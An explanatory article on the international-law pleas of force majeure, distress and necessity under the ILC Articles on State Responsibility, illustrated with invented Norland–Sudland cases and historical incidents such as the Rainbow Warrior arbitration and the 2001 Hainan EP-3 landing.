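# Force majeure, distress and necessity: three pleas that preclude wrongfulness in international law

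## What it means to preclude the wrongfulness of an act

Force majeure, distress and necessity are three pleas in the international law of state responsibility, the rules on what follows when a state breaks an obligation it owes to others. A state raises one of them when it has not met an obligation but contends that an emergency should relieve it of responsibility. It pleads force majeure if it could not have done otherwise, distress if one of its agents had to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, and necessity if it had to protect an essential interest. Lawyers call the fact behind such a plea a circumstance precluding wrongfulness. All three appear in their modern form in articles 23, 24 and 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which most writers shorten to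 the ILC Articles.

### From obligation to responsibility

States take on obligations mostly through treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law. For instance, a treaty may oblige a state to keep its aircraft out of a neighbour's airspace, and custom imposes much the same obligation where no treaty exists. The International Law Commission called the rules that impose such obligations primary rules and did not try to list them. Its articles contain secondary rules, which apply once somebody alleges that a state has broken a primary rule. They determine whether it has and what it then owes.

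Under article 2 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), an internationally wrongful act has two elements. There must be a breach, which is an act or omission that does not conform to what an obligation requires, and the conduct must be attributable to the state. Because a state can act only through people, articles 4 to 11 set out whose conduct is attributed to it. A state is responsible for its organs, from ministers and judges to soldiers and town councils, when they act in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is responsible for private persons in narrower cases, such as when it directed their conduct or later adopted it as its own. In this branch of law, an agent is a person whose acts count as acts of the state.

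State responsibility does not generally require bad intent or actual harm. Paddeu and Tams (2022), in *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*, give the example of a rule that requires states to adopt certain legislation. A state that fails to do so is in breach even before anyone has suffered. The primary rule that creates a particular obligation may still require fault or damage.

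Once both elements are present, the state is responsible and has new duties in addition to its original obligation. It must stop the conduct if it is continuing, and it must make full reparation to the injured state, the state to which it owed the obligation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, for example by an apology. When a circumstance precludes wrongfulness, the conduct still fails to match the obligation and is still the state's own, but it does not count as wrongful, so the state is not responsible and has no duty to make reparation for a wrong.

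The International Law Commission compared these circumstances to the defences and excuses of national legal systems, and Paddeu and Tams remark that the word "defences" might have worked. The Commission distinguished them from objections to a court's jurisdiction or to the admissibility of a claim, which do not excuse the state's conduct. It also distinguished them from the argument that the obligation did not cover the case, since on that view there is no breach to excuse.

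### The standing of the ILC Articles

The ILC is the United Nations body that codifies existing rules of international law and proposes ways to extend them. The General Assembly elects its members for five-year terms, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects 34 Members to Serve Five-Year Terms*. When delegates drafted the ILC's founding statute, a large majority preferred that members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, according to the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission*.

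The Commission worked on state responsibility for 45 years, from 1956 to 2001, under five special rapporteurs, the members who lead the drafting on a topic. The first, Francisco García-Amador, tried to codify the rules on injury to foreigners. A League of Nations conference at The Hague had failed to codify largely the same subject in 1930. His successor, Roberto Ago, turned the project towards secondary rules in the early 1960s, and James Crawford guided the final text to completion.

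In 2001 the Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of the articles and later consider a treaty conference. The Assembly took note of them that December and commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption" (UN General Assembly, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, 2025). No treaty has followed, and the Assembly's taking note of the articles does not by itself make them binding on any state.

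States have disagreed ever since about whether to adopt a convention. Those in favor, among them the African Group and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, expect it to bring legal certainty and give every state an equal part in the drafting. Most European states, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have resisted, largely because they fear negotiators would upset the balance of a text that courts already use. The Assembly's legal committee debated the question again in October and November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The resulting resolution, which the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly* dates to 15 December 2025, postpones the question until 2028.

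The deadlock has done little to weaken the articles in practice. Courts apply them as statements of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Paddeu and Tams found that since 2001 the International Court of Justice had cited the articles in 13 of the 38 decisions in which questions of responsibility arose, and that investment tribunals had cited them in 219 decisions by 2020. Both studied under Crawford and judge the articles favourably, but they list the Court's decisions one by one and acknowledge weaknesses, some of which bear directly on emergency pleas. Adjudicators at the World Trade Organization have been more hesitant over circumstances precluding wrongfulness than over attribution, and investment tribunals have been inconsistent about necessity. Writers have also disagreed about necessity for longer than about any other plea, although the International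 Court of Justice accepted it as custom in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute about dams on the Danube.

### Six circumstances, three of them emergencies

The ILC Articles contain six circumstances precluding wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Consent is one state's permission for another to do something that would otherwise breach an obligation owed to the consenting state. It covers only what that state agreed to, so a state that lets a neighbour's airliners fly over its territory has not consented to troop transports. Self-defence is the use of force against an armed attack, within the limits of the United Nations Charter. A countermeasure is a non-forcible breach that an injured state commits in response to an earlier wrong, to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm.

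Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on something the other state did. It agreed, attacked, or broke an obligation first, which weakens its complaint. The three emergency pleas can apply even when the state whose border or treaty right was violated gave no permission and did no wrong. This partly explains why the Commission attached conditions to them. They also joined the list later. The preparatory papers for the 1930 conference included only self-defence and reprisals (roughly, today's countermeasures) as circumstances in which a state could decline responsibility.

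### A shield, and its limits

The International Law Commission described the circumstances precluding wrongfulness as "a shield rather than a sword". A state can use one as a defence against a claim for breach, but the obligation stays in force. Under article 27, the state must again comply with the obligation if, and to the extent that, the circumstance no longer exists.

Suppose a coastal state has promised a landlocked neighbour the use of a port, and an earthquake blocks the harbour. While no ship can get in, the coastal state commits no wrong by failing to provide berths. Once dredgers have cleared half of the quays, it owes the neighbour the use of that half, because the words "to the extent" in article 27 cover a gradual return to performance. If it still keeps the neighbour out after the harbour is open, it is in breach from then on.

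The coastal state could end the obligation permanently only under the law of treaties, which sets stricter conditions. Article 61 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to terminate a treaty for impossibility only if something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. A blocked channel would not meet that test, though an earthquake that permanently sank the port might. Even then, the treaty would end only if at least one party decided to end it.

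A state that relies on one of these pleas must prove that it applies. The Commission left rules of evidence out of the articles, but its commentary explains where the burden lies. In principle, the claimant state has to establish that the other state is responsible. Once there is conduct that conflicts with an obligation and is attributable to the other state, however, the invoking state (the one that relies on the plea) must justify or excuse what it did. The Commission reasoned that often only the invoking state knows the facts fully. A neighbour with radar evidence that an aircraft entered its airspace, for example, can hardly show what the cockpit instruments read or what orders the pilot had.

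Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. Such a norm is one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no departure, even by agreement. The Commission found that relatively few had gained recognition, and named the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, together with the right to self-determination. A government therefore cannot plead necessity for torturing a prisoner, however grave the peril it hoped to avert. The facts behind a plea may still count in deciding whether a state has broken a peremptory norm at all. For example, foreign troops who are in a country for a lawful purpose, with its valid consent, are not committing aggression against it.

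### One border crossing in three versions

Under article 23, on force majeure, a breach is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made performance materially impossible. It is not enough that performance was difficult or costly. Under article 24, on distress, a breach is not wrongful if the person who acted for the state was in a situation of distress and had no other reasonable way to save his or her own life or the lives of people in his or her care.

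The Commission worded article 25 in the negative because it worried about abuse. A state may not plead necessity unless the breach was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole. The second paragraph of each of the three articles bars the plea in certain cases, chiefly where the state helped cause the emergency.

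An invented case shows how similar the pleas can be. Two neighbouring states, Norland and Sudland, have a treaty that bars each from sending state aircraft into the other's airspace without permission. A Norland government aircraft with a crew of four crosses the border without permission. The crossing looks the same on Sudland's radar whichever of the following stories is true.

Perhaps a storm has wrecked the controls, and the wind carries the aircraft south. Nobody aboard could have kept it on the Norland side. This suggests force majeure. The International Law Commission gave a very similar example of material impossibility, in which weather damage or loss of control forces a state aircraft into foreign airspace.

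Suppose instead that the controls work, but ice is building up on the wings. The nearest runway in Norland lies behind mountains that the aircraft can no longer clear, and there is an airfield ten kilometres inside Sudland. The pilot can obey the treaty, but she and her crew will very probably die if she does, so she turns south. Because she decided to turn, the plea that fits is distress, not force majeure. On the Commission's account, a person in distress does not act involuntarily, even though the peril leaves no real choice. The Commission admitted, however, that in past incidents where aircraft had strayed across borders in bad weather, it was not always clear which of the two pleas was involved.

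In the last version the aircraft is sound and its crew safe. A river embankment just inside Sudland has collapsed, and the water will reach a Norland town within hours. Norland's officials cannot reach anyone in Sudland who can give permission, so they order the aircraft across to drop rock and sandbags into the gap. Lives are at stake here too, but the pilot has no special relationship with the townspeople, as a captain has with passengers. The Commission confined distress to agents who save themselves or people with whom they have such a relationship, and left more general emergencies to necessity. Norland would have to argue that the town's safety is an essential interest, that the flight was the only way to protect it, and that Sudland's own essential interests did not seriously suffer. The plea would fail if engineers could have held the water back from the Norland side, even at greater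 expense. If an authorized person in Sudland had agreed to the flight, Norland would have had consent and would not have needed an emergency plea.

Force majeure applies when there was no choice, as with an aircraft adrift in a storm. Distress and necessity both involve a choice, but they differ in whose lives were at stake. A state can plead distress when its pilot makes for an airfield to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. If the lives at stake were not in the pilot's care, as on a flood mission, the plea is necessity, and the question is what interest the state was protecting.

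Force majeure precludes wrongfulness only while it lasts. If the storm passes and the pilot of the crippled aircraft regains control over Sudland, with enough fuel and a safe route home, the force majeure ends and the duty to stay out applies again. She is allowed the time she needs to turn round and leave. If she flies on to photograph an air base, Norland has no plea for that part of the journey.

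## Force majeure: the state had no choice

When the storm carried the Norland aircraft over the border, nobody on board decided to enter Sudland. The International Law Commission describes such conduct as involuntary, or at least as involving "no element of free choice". A government that chose to break an obligation because the alternatives were worse cannot plead force majeure, even if any sensible government would have done the same.

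The plea rests on the maxim *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur*, nobody is bound to do the impossible. The International Law Commission (1980) published a 1978 study by its Secretariat of how states, courts and scholars had used the plea. The Secretariat found that states had raised force majeure in practically every area of international law, from the treatment of foreigners during riots to neutrality and public debt. It also concluded that a state can plead force majeure whether its obligation comes from a treaty, custom or a court's judgment.

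### The elements of article 23

Article 23 first requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event. The International Law Commission considers a force irresistible if the state could not avoid or oppose it by its own means, and an event unforeseen if the state did not foresee it and it was not of an easily foreseeable kind. A hurricane that forecasters have tracked for a week is foreseen, but it still qualifies as an irresistible force because Norland cannot stop it. If a hidden manufacturing fault jams an aircraft's rudder, Norland would have to argue that the failure was unforeseen, because mechanics could have replaced the part had they known about it. Norland could hardly argue this if the same fault had already grounded three other aircraft.

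The two alternatives reflect an old distinction between force majeure in a strict sense and a "fortuitous event". The International Law Commission's Secretariat noted that writers had debated for centuries whether the terms were synonyms. On one account, people with full warning could have avoided a fortuitous event but not force majeure. International lawyers normally use "force majeure" for both. The French term puzzled English judges for a time. In a 1915 contract case, Mr Justice Bailhache gave it a wider meaning than "act of God", partly because a "foreign gentleman" had put it into the contract.

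The force or event must also be beyond the state's control. The Secretariat took this to mean that it must not result from the state's own wilful behaviour, though it need not come from wholly outside the state. If a Norland pilot loses consciousness in flight, the cause lies inside a state aircraft and a state agent, but Norland did not will it. By contrast, when Burundi pleaded impossibility against a Libyan investment company, the arbitrators rejected the plea because the alleged impossibility resulted from Burundi's unilateral decision.

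This condition is harder for a state to meet than for a private company. The Secretariat quoted the jurist Paul Reuter's observation that the larger the community that pleads force majeure, the fewer external factors remain. He had in mind states that blamed shortages of money or foreign exchange. Exchange controls that stop an importer from buying dollars are external to the importer, but not to the government that imposed them.

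The event must also have caused the breach. Suppose Norland owes Sudland a shipment of grain by 1 June, and a flood washes out the only railway on 20 May. If Norland's cabinet had already voted in April to keep the grain at home, Norland would find it hard to show that its failure to deliver was "due to" the flood. Similarly, a flood in one province would not explain why the finance ministry missed an electronic payment.

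Finally, the event must have made performance materially impossible. The International Law Commission found that many pleas of impossibility failed because performance had only become more difficult.

### Weather, insurgents and coercion

The clearest cases involve natural events. The Commission listed storms, earthquakes, floods and drought, and noted that states have accepted the plea for storm-driven aircraft. Some treaties governing conduct at sea include the exception in the obligation itself. Under article 18 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a foreign ship exercising its right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial waters must normally keep moving, but it may stop and anchor if force majeure or distress makes that necessary. A ship that anchors for this reason has complied with the treaty, so its state does not need to invoke article 23. The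 Commission nevertheless treated such clauses as evidence that states recognize a general principle.

Human action can also make performance impossible. The Commission's examples were an insurrection that takes part of the state's territory out of its control and a third state's military operations that devastate an area. If rebels hold the valley through which Norland promised to let Sudland's freight trains run, Norland cannot keep its promise. Claims commissions, which pairs of states set up to settle claims by each other's nationals, often used similar reasoning when rebels had injured foreigners. They held that the territorial state was not responsible because it could not have foreseen the attack. An American-British commission did so in 1873 over a raid on St Albans. This reasoning would not help a government that had a week's warning of the attack and troops nearby.

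Coercion qualifies if it involves force imposed on the state and leaves it no real possibility of escaping the effects. Suppose that a third country, Westland, occupies Norland's ports and turns away Sudland's ships, which Norland has promised to admit. Norland's army is too weak to retake the ports, so Norland can plead force majeure. If Westland had merely threatened to raise tariffs unless Norland closed the ports itself, Norland would have faced an unpleasant choice, and the plea would fail. When Westland occupies the ports, Sudland may still have a claim against Westland. Under a rule already in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (1999), and now in article 18 of the ILC Articles, a state that coerces another is responsible for the resulting act if the act would have been wrongful without the coercion and the coercing state knew the circumstances.

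An accident does not amount to force majeure if proper care would have prevented it. In 1906 the American warship USS Chattanooga was entering the Chinese harbour of Chefoo by the public channel while the crew of a French warship, the Dupetit Thouars, held rifle practice. A French bullet mortally wounded an American officer, Lieutenant England. The United States accepted that his death was an accident but denied that it was unavoidable, because the officers in charge of the practice had failed to stop the firing when the Chattanooga came into the line of fire. The United States obtained reparation.

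The International Law Commission also cited two bombings of towns in neutral Switzerland during the First World War. German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy in 1917. Both bombings were attributed to the airmen's negligence, and each government undertook to punish those responsible and make reparation for the damage.

### Why hardship is not impossibility

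The most common mistake with force majeure is to treat hardship as impossibility, and governments are especially prone to it when they owe money. In the Russian Indemnity arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire had been late paying about 6 million francs it owed to Russian claimants. It argued that its finances were so bad that the delay was due to force majeure. The tribunal accepted that force majeure exists in international law but rejected the plea.

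The tribunal's reasoning has caused confusion ever since. According to the International Law Commission's Secretariat, the tribunal rejected the plea because payment would not have "imperilled the existence of the Ottoman Empire" or gravely jeopardized its internal or external situation. This finding is about how dangerous payment would have been and does not directly address whether the treasury was able to pay. The Secretariat therefore thought that the tribunal's words might express something closer to necessity, and the Commission later described the Ottoman plea as more like necessity. Yet in its commentary on article 23, the Commission also summarized the award as finding that payment was not materially impossible.

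The French jurist Jules Basdevant, however, accepted the Ottoman Empire's label and regarded the award as a basic formulation of force majeure. He preferred that plea to necessity because it was better established and, in his view, less likely to invite exaggerated claims. His concern about abuse was reasonable, but relying on force majeure could make abuse easier. Article 25 rules out necessity where the breach would seriously impair the other side's essential interests. Article 23, which covers force majeure, has no such condition, presumably because there is little point in balancing interests when a state had no choice. A government that could pass off a hard choice as force majeure would therefore avoid that test.

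The Secretariat distinguished force majeure, which is a reaction to an event that has already occurred, from necessity, in which a state acts to avert a danger. An empire that says payment would ruin it is describing a danger, so its plea is closer to necessity. Its case would be closer to force majeure if its only gold shipment had sunk on the way to its creditor, although it would still have to show that it had no other means of paying.

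The Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected force majeure in two more debt disputes in 1929. In the Serbian Loans and Brazilian Loans cases, French bondholders wanted payment at the value of gold, while the borrowers wanted to pay in paper francs that had lost much of their value. The Court acknowledged force majeure as a general principle of law but held that the facts did not support the plea. Paying at gold value would have cost the borrowers more, but they could still have done so.

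The plea succeeded in the Lighthouses arbitration between France and Greece. In 1915 the Greek government requisitioned a lighthouse that belonged to a French company, and enemy action later destroyed it. France claimed restoration of the lighthouse, but the tribunal refused on grounds of force majeure. Although Greece had chosen to requisition the lighthouse, it had not chosen its destruction, which made returning it impossible. A debtor government is rarely in this position, because it can usually raise taxes, borrow or sell something.

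Investment tribunals have taken the same approach to economic crises. The American energy companies Enron and Sempra brought claims against Argentina after its financial collapse, and the tribunals held that article 23 does not cover performance that a political or economic crisis has made more difficult, according to UNSW CIBEL (2023). A state may do better if its own law governs the dispute, since national rules on force majeure can be more lenient. In Autopista's case against Venezuela, the tribunal found that international law did not impose a different standard that would displace the applicable national law. A force majeure defence may therefore succeed against a contract claim but fail against a treaty claim arising from the same events.

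### How impossible must performance be?

In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, where France relied on force majeure among other pleas, the tribunal required "absolute and material impossibility". Read literally, this is a very demanding standard. Suppose Norland must let Sudland's trucks use a road, but retreating troops have mined it. Norland could in theory clear the road within a day by sending untrained conscripts ahead of the trucks, though many conscripts would die. If only absolute impossibility counts, Norland cannot plead force majeure, because it could have met its obligation.

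The International Law Commission's Secretariat had warned against insisting in advance that impossibility must be absolute and objective in every case, though it agreed that mere difficulty is not enough. It mentioned a middle course for relative impossibility, where performance is conceivable but beyond what the particular state can manage. This was García-Amador's 1961 proposal, made as special rapporteur, that force majeure should still count as an extenuating circumstance when it did not exonerate the state.

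The 2001 text leaves some room for the Secretariat's view because it requires performance to be impossible "in the circumstances". Norland could therefore argue that the road was impassable until trained engineers had cleared it. Norland could also plead necessity, which does not require impossibility, but it would have to meet the stricter conditions of article 25.

Recent decisions have kept to the strict standard. A United Nations compilation of April 2025 covers 88 new cases in which courts and tribunals referred to the ILC Articles between February 2022 and January 2025. It quotes only two under article 23. One is the February 2023 award in Iraq v. Türkiye, an arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The tribunal treated article 23 as customary law and adopted the Rainbow Warrior test. It held that circumstances which make performance more difficult or burdensome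 do not meet that high threshold.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the other decision in May 2023, in Núñez Naranjo and others v. Ecuador, a case about enforced disappearance. As the United Nations reports, the Court required proof that the circumstances had made it impossible for Ecuador to meet its obligations, and it found that Ecuador's account did not prove this. The Court added that force majeure cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and it counts the prohibition of enforced disappearance among those norms, so the plea would have failed even with better evidence.

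Neither extract deals with the Covid-19 pandemic, although lawyers expected states to plead force majeure because of it. In March 2020, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *COVID-19 and Investment Treaty Claims* (2020) predicted that the outbreak might count as an unforeseen event or an irresistible force, but that states would struggle to prove material impossibility. For example, if Norland closes its main airport to slow the spread of a virus, aircraft can still land there, but the government has decided not to let them. That decision may be wise, but Norland would have to defend it as necessity. Norland has a much better case for force majeure if so many air traffic controllers are in hospital that nobody can staff the tower.

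The same distinction applies in war. A state cannot pump oil through a pipeline that an enemy has bombed, but a state that diverts the oil to its own army has made a decision, however desperate its position.

### A state that cannot know

The Commission's 1979 draft was broader than the present article 23 because it also covered a state for which it was materially impossible to know that its conduct did not conform to the obligation. Suppose that a hidden fault makes the Norland aircraft's navigation system display the wrong position. The pilot has full control and chooses her course freely, but she crosses into Sudland unintentionally because she believes that she is well inside Norland.

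The text that the drafting committee presented in July 1999, which is in the International Law Commission's record of the meeting, no longer referred to knowledge and is almost the same as the final article. Read literally, the old wording might have helped a government that knew all the facts but misunderstood the law, and its removal ruled out that argument.

The pilot with the faulty display may still have a defence under the 2001 text. The fault was unforeseen, and one can argue that it made compliance materially impossible in the circumstances, since the pilot could not keep to one side of the border without knowing the aircraft's position. The International Law Commission gave this argument some support when it cited accidental bombings of neutral territory due to navigational errors alongside cases of aircraft driven off course by weather. But the airmen over Switzerland also made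 errors, and they were negligent. Norland would be responsible for the intrusion if its pilot had a second instrument that showed the true position and never looked at it.

### Excusing a breach and ending a treaty

Force majeure excuses a breach, while article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines whether a party may terminate, withdraw from or suspend the treaty. The coastal state with the blocked harbour could not terminate its treaty under article 61, because the impossibility was temporary. At most, it could suspend the treaty until ships could enter again.

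Force majeure and article 61 overlap only partly. The International Law Commission's Secretariat pointed out that many cases of force majeure give no ground for terminating a treaty, and that not every impossibility under article 61 is a case of force majeure. Article 61 applies only to treaties, while force majeure can also excuse the breach of a customary rule that no single state could terminate. If a treaty has already ended or the parties have suspended the relevant obligation, force majeure does not arise, because the state has no obligation to perform.

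Governments deliberately made article 61 narrow. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, one proposal would have extended it to a state that could not make certain payments because of serious financial difficulties. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice recalled that the participating states had recognized such difficulties could preclude the wrongfulness of non-payment. But these states refused to accept financial difficulties as a ground for terminating or suspending a treaty, because they wanted treaties to be stable.

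That history seems to conflict with the International Law Commission's statement that an economic crisis which makes performance more difficult is not force majeure. The two positions are compatible if the financial difficulty is so extreme that the state cannot pay. Suppose Norland owes a payment in dollars, and an invading army has seized its reserves and cut its banks off from every foreign lender. Norland cannot pay on the due date. If Norland still has the dollars but needs them to import medicine, it can pay, so it must plead necessity and argue that it had good reason not to.

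## Distress: saving lives in the agent's care

The Norland pilot with ice on her plane's wings could have obeyed the treaty, but she and her crew would probably have died. Article 24 of the ILC Articles provides the plea of distress for decisions like hers.

The International Law Commission regarded the pilot's choice as real but "effectively nullified by the situation of peril". The choice is real because she compares her options and could have taken another one. Sudland can therefore ask whether she overlooked a safe runway in Norland, a question that would be pointless if she had lost control of the aircraft in a storm. The peril nullifies the choice because the law does not expect anyone to die to avoid crossing a border.

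Older writers called distress "relative impossibility". In a 1979 report to the International Law Commission, its special rapporteur, Roberto Ago, contrasted it with the absolute impossibility of a pilot who loses control and crosses the border despite every effort to avoid it. He observed that people more often than not called both situations force majeure. The legal scholar Oliver Lissitzyn did so in a 1953 article about aircraft that intrude into foreign airspace. He wrote that a pilot may know she is entering without permission. But if she would otherwise probably have to crash-land or ditch in the sea, the risk may be so unreasonable that her entry counts as forced.

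Lissitzyn's description of the pilot's position is still accurate, but the Commission treats distress as a separate plea, which requires different evidence. To plead force majeure, Norland would have to prove that the pilot could not steer away from the border. If it pleads distress instead, it can admit that she steered towards the border, but it must prove what would have happened to the people on board if she had not.

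### The agent's peril, not the state's

In Article 24, "the author of the act" means the person whose conduct the state has to answer for. Enrique Candioti, chairman of the Commission's drafting committee, stressed when he presented the article in 1999 that this person, and not the state, is in distress (International Law Commission, *Summary record of the 2605th meeting*, 1999). A government that faces famine or bankruptcy therefore needs another plea. The person in danger must also be acting for the state. If a private Norland airline makes an emergency landing in Sudland, the landing is not normally Norland's own act, so Norland has no breach to excuse.

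An earlier draft required "extreme" distress. The committee deleted "extreme" because it seemed to add a condition that nobody had intended, and because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses "distress" alone.

The committee had more difficulty with agents who misjudge the danger. James Crawford, by then the special rapporteur, had proposed that the agent must have reasonably believed life was at risk, based on information the agent had or should have had. The committee agreed that a completely objective test would not work and wanted some flexibility, but not too much. It did not adopt Crawford's wording, and instead required that the agent had "no other reasonable way" of saving life. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission described that phrase as establishing an objective test, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's discussion two years earlier.

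Suppose a faulty warning light indicates that an engine is on fire, so the Norland pilot lands in Sudland, where mechanics find no fire. Under Crawford's wording, Norland would have a good plea if she had reason to trust the light. Under the adopted wording, Sudland can argue that there was never a situation of distress. Norland's best reply is that nobody can inspect an engine in flight, so whether landing was a reasonable way of saving lives must be judged by what the pilot could know at the time.

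Nearly all the early incidents involved sea or air borders, and writers disagreed about whether the plea applied beyond them. Ago imagined an official who flees from rioters intent on killing him and takes refuge in a foreign embassy without permission. Ago thought the reasoning behind distress also applied to this case, at least by analogy. He did not expect the plea to extend to many other situations, because one person trying to stay alive has few opportunities to break a state's most important obligations. The 2001 commentary confirms that article 24 is not limited to ships and aircraft.

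The nationality of the people in danger is irrelevant. The Commission reasoned that the interest at stake is the immediate one of saving lives, rather than some other state interest. If the Norland aircraft has two Sudland diplomats and a Westland engineer on board, their lives count as much as the crew's. By the same logic, a shared nationality should not be enough to bring people within the plea. If a Norland helicopter crew flew into Sudland without permission to lift Norland tourists off the roof of a burning hotel, the tourists would not be in the crew's care merely because they were Norland nationals.

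### Yugoslavia in 1946 and Iceland in 1975

On 9 and 19 August 1946, two American military aircraft entered Yugoslav airspace without authorization, and Yugoslav air defences attacked both. One made a forced landing and the other crashed. The United States protested that the aircraft had entered only to escape serious danger. Yugoslavia replied that American aircraft crossed its border so often that the crossings must be deliberate. On 30 August, the Yugoslav chargé d'affaires told the State Department that Marshal Tito had forbidden any firing on unauthorized aircraft, and that Yugoslavia expected the United States to prevent such flights "except in the case of emergency or bad weather".

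The American reply of 3 September contained two excuses. The Acting Secretary of State wrote that American aircraft would not cross without clearance unless circumstances beyond their control forced them to, and he mentioned bad weather, loss of direction and mechanical trouble. He also presumed Yugoslavia would recognize that an aircraft may change course to seek safety if it and its occupants are in danger. Only the second excuse is a case of distress, but Ago, in his report to the International Law Commission, also used the exchange of notes as evidence for force majeure.

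Ago concluded that the two governments agreed on the principle, and the notes largely support him. But Yugoslavia also said in its note that the two sides could agree on arrangements for emergencies and bad weather. One could read this as an offer to negotiate an exception rather than an admission that one already existed. The American statement about a change of course was also only a presumption.

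On the night of 10 December 1975, during a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, British naval vessels entered Icelandic territorial waters. Britain told the United Nations Security Council that they had been looking for "shelter from severe weather", which it said customary law allowed. Iceland answered that the vessels had come only to provoke an incident. It did not deny that ships in distress could enter its waters, although denying this would have helped its case.

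These incidents are good evidence that states accept the plea, because the governments that accepted it were the ones complaining about an intrusion, but they are weaker evidence of its limits. Severe weather can make shelter sensible without endangering anyone's life, and Britain's statement, as the Commission reports it, does not make clear whether lives were in danger. Under article 24, Britain would have to show that its crews could not safely have stayed outside Icelandic waters.

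### The landing on Hainan

A later incident shows how an emergency can change from force majeure to distress within minutes. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3, a naval surveillance aircraft with 24 people on board, collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control, then landed without clearance at a military airfield on Hainan. China held the crew for eleven days and released them after the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance.

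Under the Commission's classification, the EP-3's entry into Chinese airspace fits distress, since the pilot could have stayed out, but only at a terrible risk to 24 people. The collision took place far outside that airspace, and by the time the aircraft reached the coast, its pilot was flying it towards a runway he had chosen. He could have ditched in the sea or ordered the crew to bail out, which are the kinds of alternatives Lissitzyn had in mind when he called an entry forced. Force majeure would have been the natural plea if the aircraft had tumbled out of control into Chinese airspace.

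Which plea applies therefore depends on the pilot's control of the aircraft when it crossed into foreign airspace, not on severe damage alone. If the collision had jammed the EP-3's rudder so that it could fly only towards Hainan, force majeure would have applied even though the pilot was still at the controls and wanted to land there.

The two governments also blamed each other for the collision. China said the EP-3 had veered into the fighter, and the United States said the fighter had flown dangerously close. If the United States had pleaded distress, a tribunal would have had to resolve this dispute before accepting the plea, because a state cannot rely on distress that is due to its own conduct. The surveillance mission alone would probably not have defeated the plea, because the International Law Commission accepted that a state in distress has often contributed indirectly to its own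 predicament, and it wanted to give priority to saving lives.

### Why only a threat to life counts

In 1979 Ago was inclined to think that an agent could plead distress to protect something other than life. He pointed out that governments usually spoke only of "distress", which might include serious danger short of a threat to life. He also argued that a threat to physical integrity could severely restrict a person's freedom of decision. If distress excuses an act because fear leaves the agent no real choice, the prospect of losing both legs should count for nearly as much as the prospect of death.

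In 2001 the Commission limited distress to threats to life, although the Rainbow Warrior tribunal had apparently accepted that a serious health risk was enough. The Commission reasoned that it would be difficult to say where the plea should stop if it covered lesser threats, and that other solutions are likely to be available when nobody's life appears to be in danger.

Both reasons have some force, but the limit can still produce a harsh result. Imagine a passenger on a Norland government aircraft will go blind unless a surgeon operates within the hour, and the only hospital within reach is in Sudland. Landing there would harm nobody. Norland cannot plead distress under article 24, and it would struggle to show that one passenger's eyesight is an essential interest of the state, as necessity requires. In practice the pilot would call Sudland's air traffic controllers, who would probably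 give permission, so the Commission was right to expect other solutions. But if nobody answers the radio, landing without permission would probably be wrongful.

The worry about a lower limit is less convincing, because the Commission could have extended article 24 to permanent and serious injury without covering minor ailments. National criminal codes draw such lines, and judges apply them. But disputes between states seldom reach a judge, so an intruding government would often be the first, and perhaps the only one, to decide whether an injury was serious enough. A rule confined to threats to life gives that government less discretion.

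It is not always clear whether a situation threatens life. The Commission noted that an emergency in an aircraft will usually involve an obvious threat to life, but that other cases vary widely. Illness is the most difficult of these. A doctor can rarely promise that a patient with a burst appendix will survive without an operation, and article 24 does not specify how likely death must be.

### The crew, the ship and the cargo

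A rule that protects only life does not cover a captain who wants to save an empty ship. Some law of the sea treaties are broader. The rule that lets a foreign ship stop in territorial waters because of distress also lets it stop to help persons, ships or aircraft in danger, as Ago noted in his report to the International Law Commission. A 1954 convention against oil pollution allows a ship to discharge oil at sea to save life or to prevent damage to the ship or its cargo. A 1972 convention on the dumping of waste makes an exception for the safety of human life, vessels, aircraft and platforms.

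These treaties do not widen article 24. A captain who pumps out oil to save his cargo complies with the 1954 convention because it makes an exception for this. A state whose treaty has no such exception cannot rely on another treaty's and must turn to article 24, which does not cover saving cargo.

Courts have more often had to decide what a coastal state may do to a private ship that comes in from a storm. The best-known example is the Rebecca, an American schooner that put into Tampico, Mexico, in 1884. Mexican officials seized merchandise on board for a customs offence. In 1929 the Mexico-United States General Claims Commission held the seizure unlawful because the ship's entry had been reasonably necessary and not "a mere matter of convenience". Canadian courts of the 1930s used stricter wording, such as the test of "real and irresistible distress" in Rex v. Flahaut (1935).

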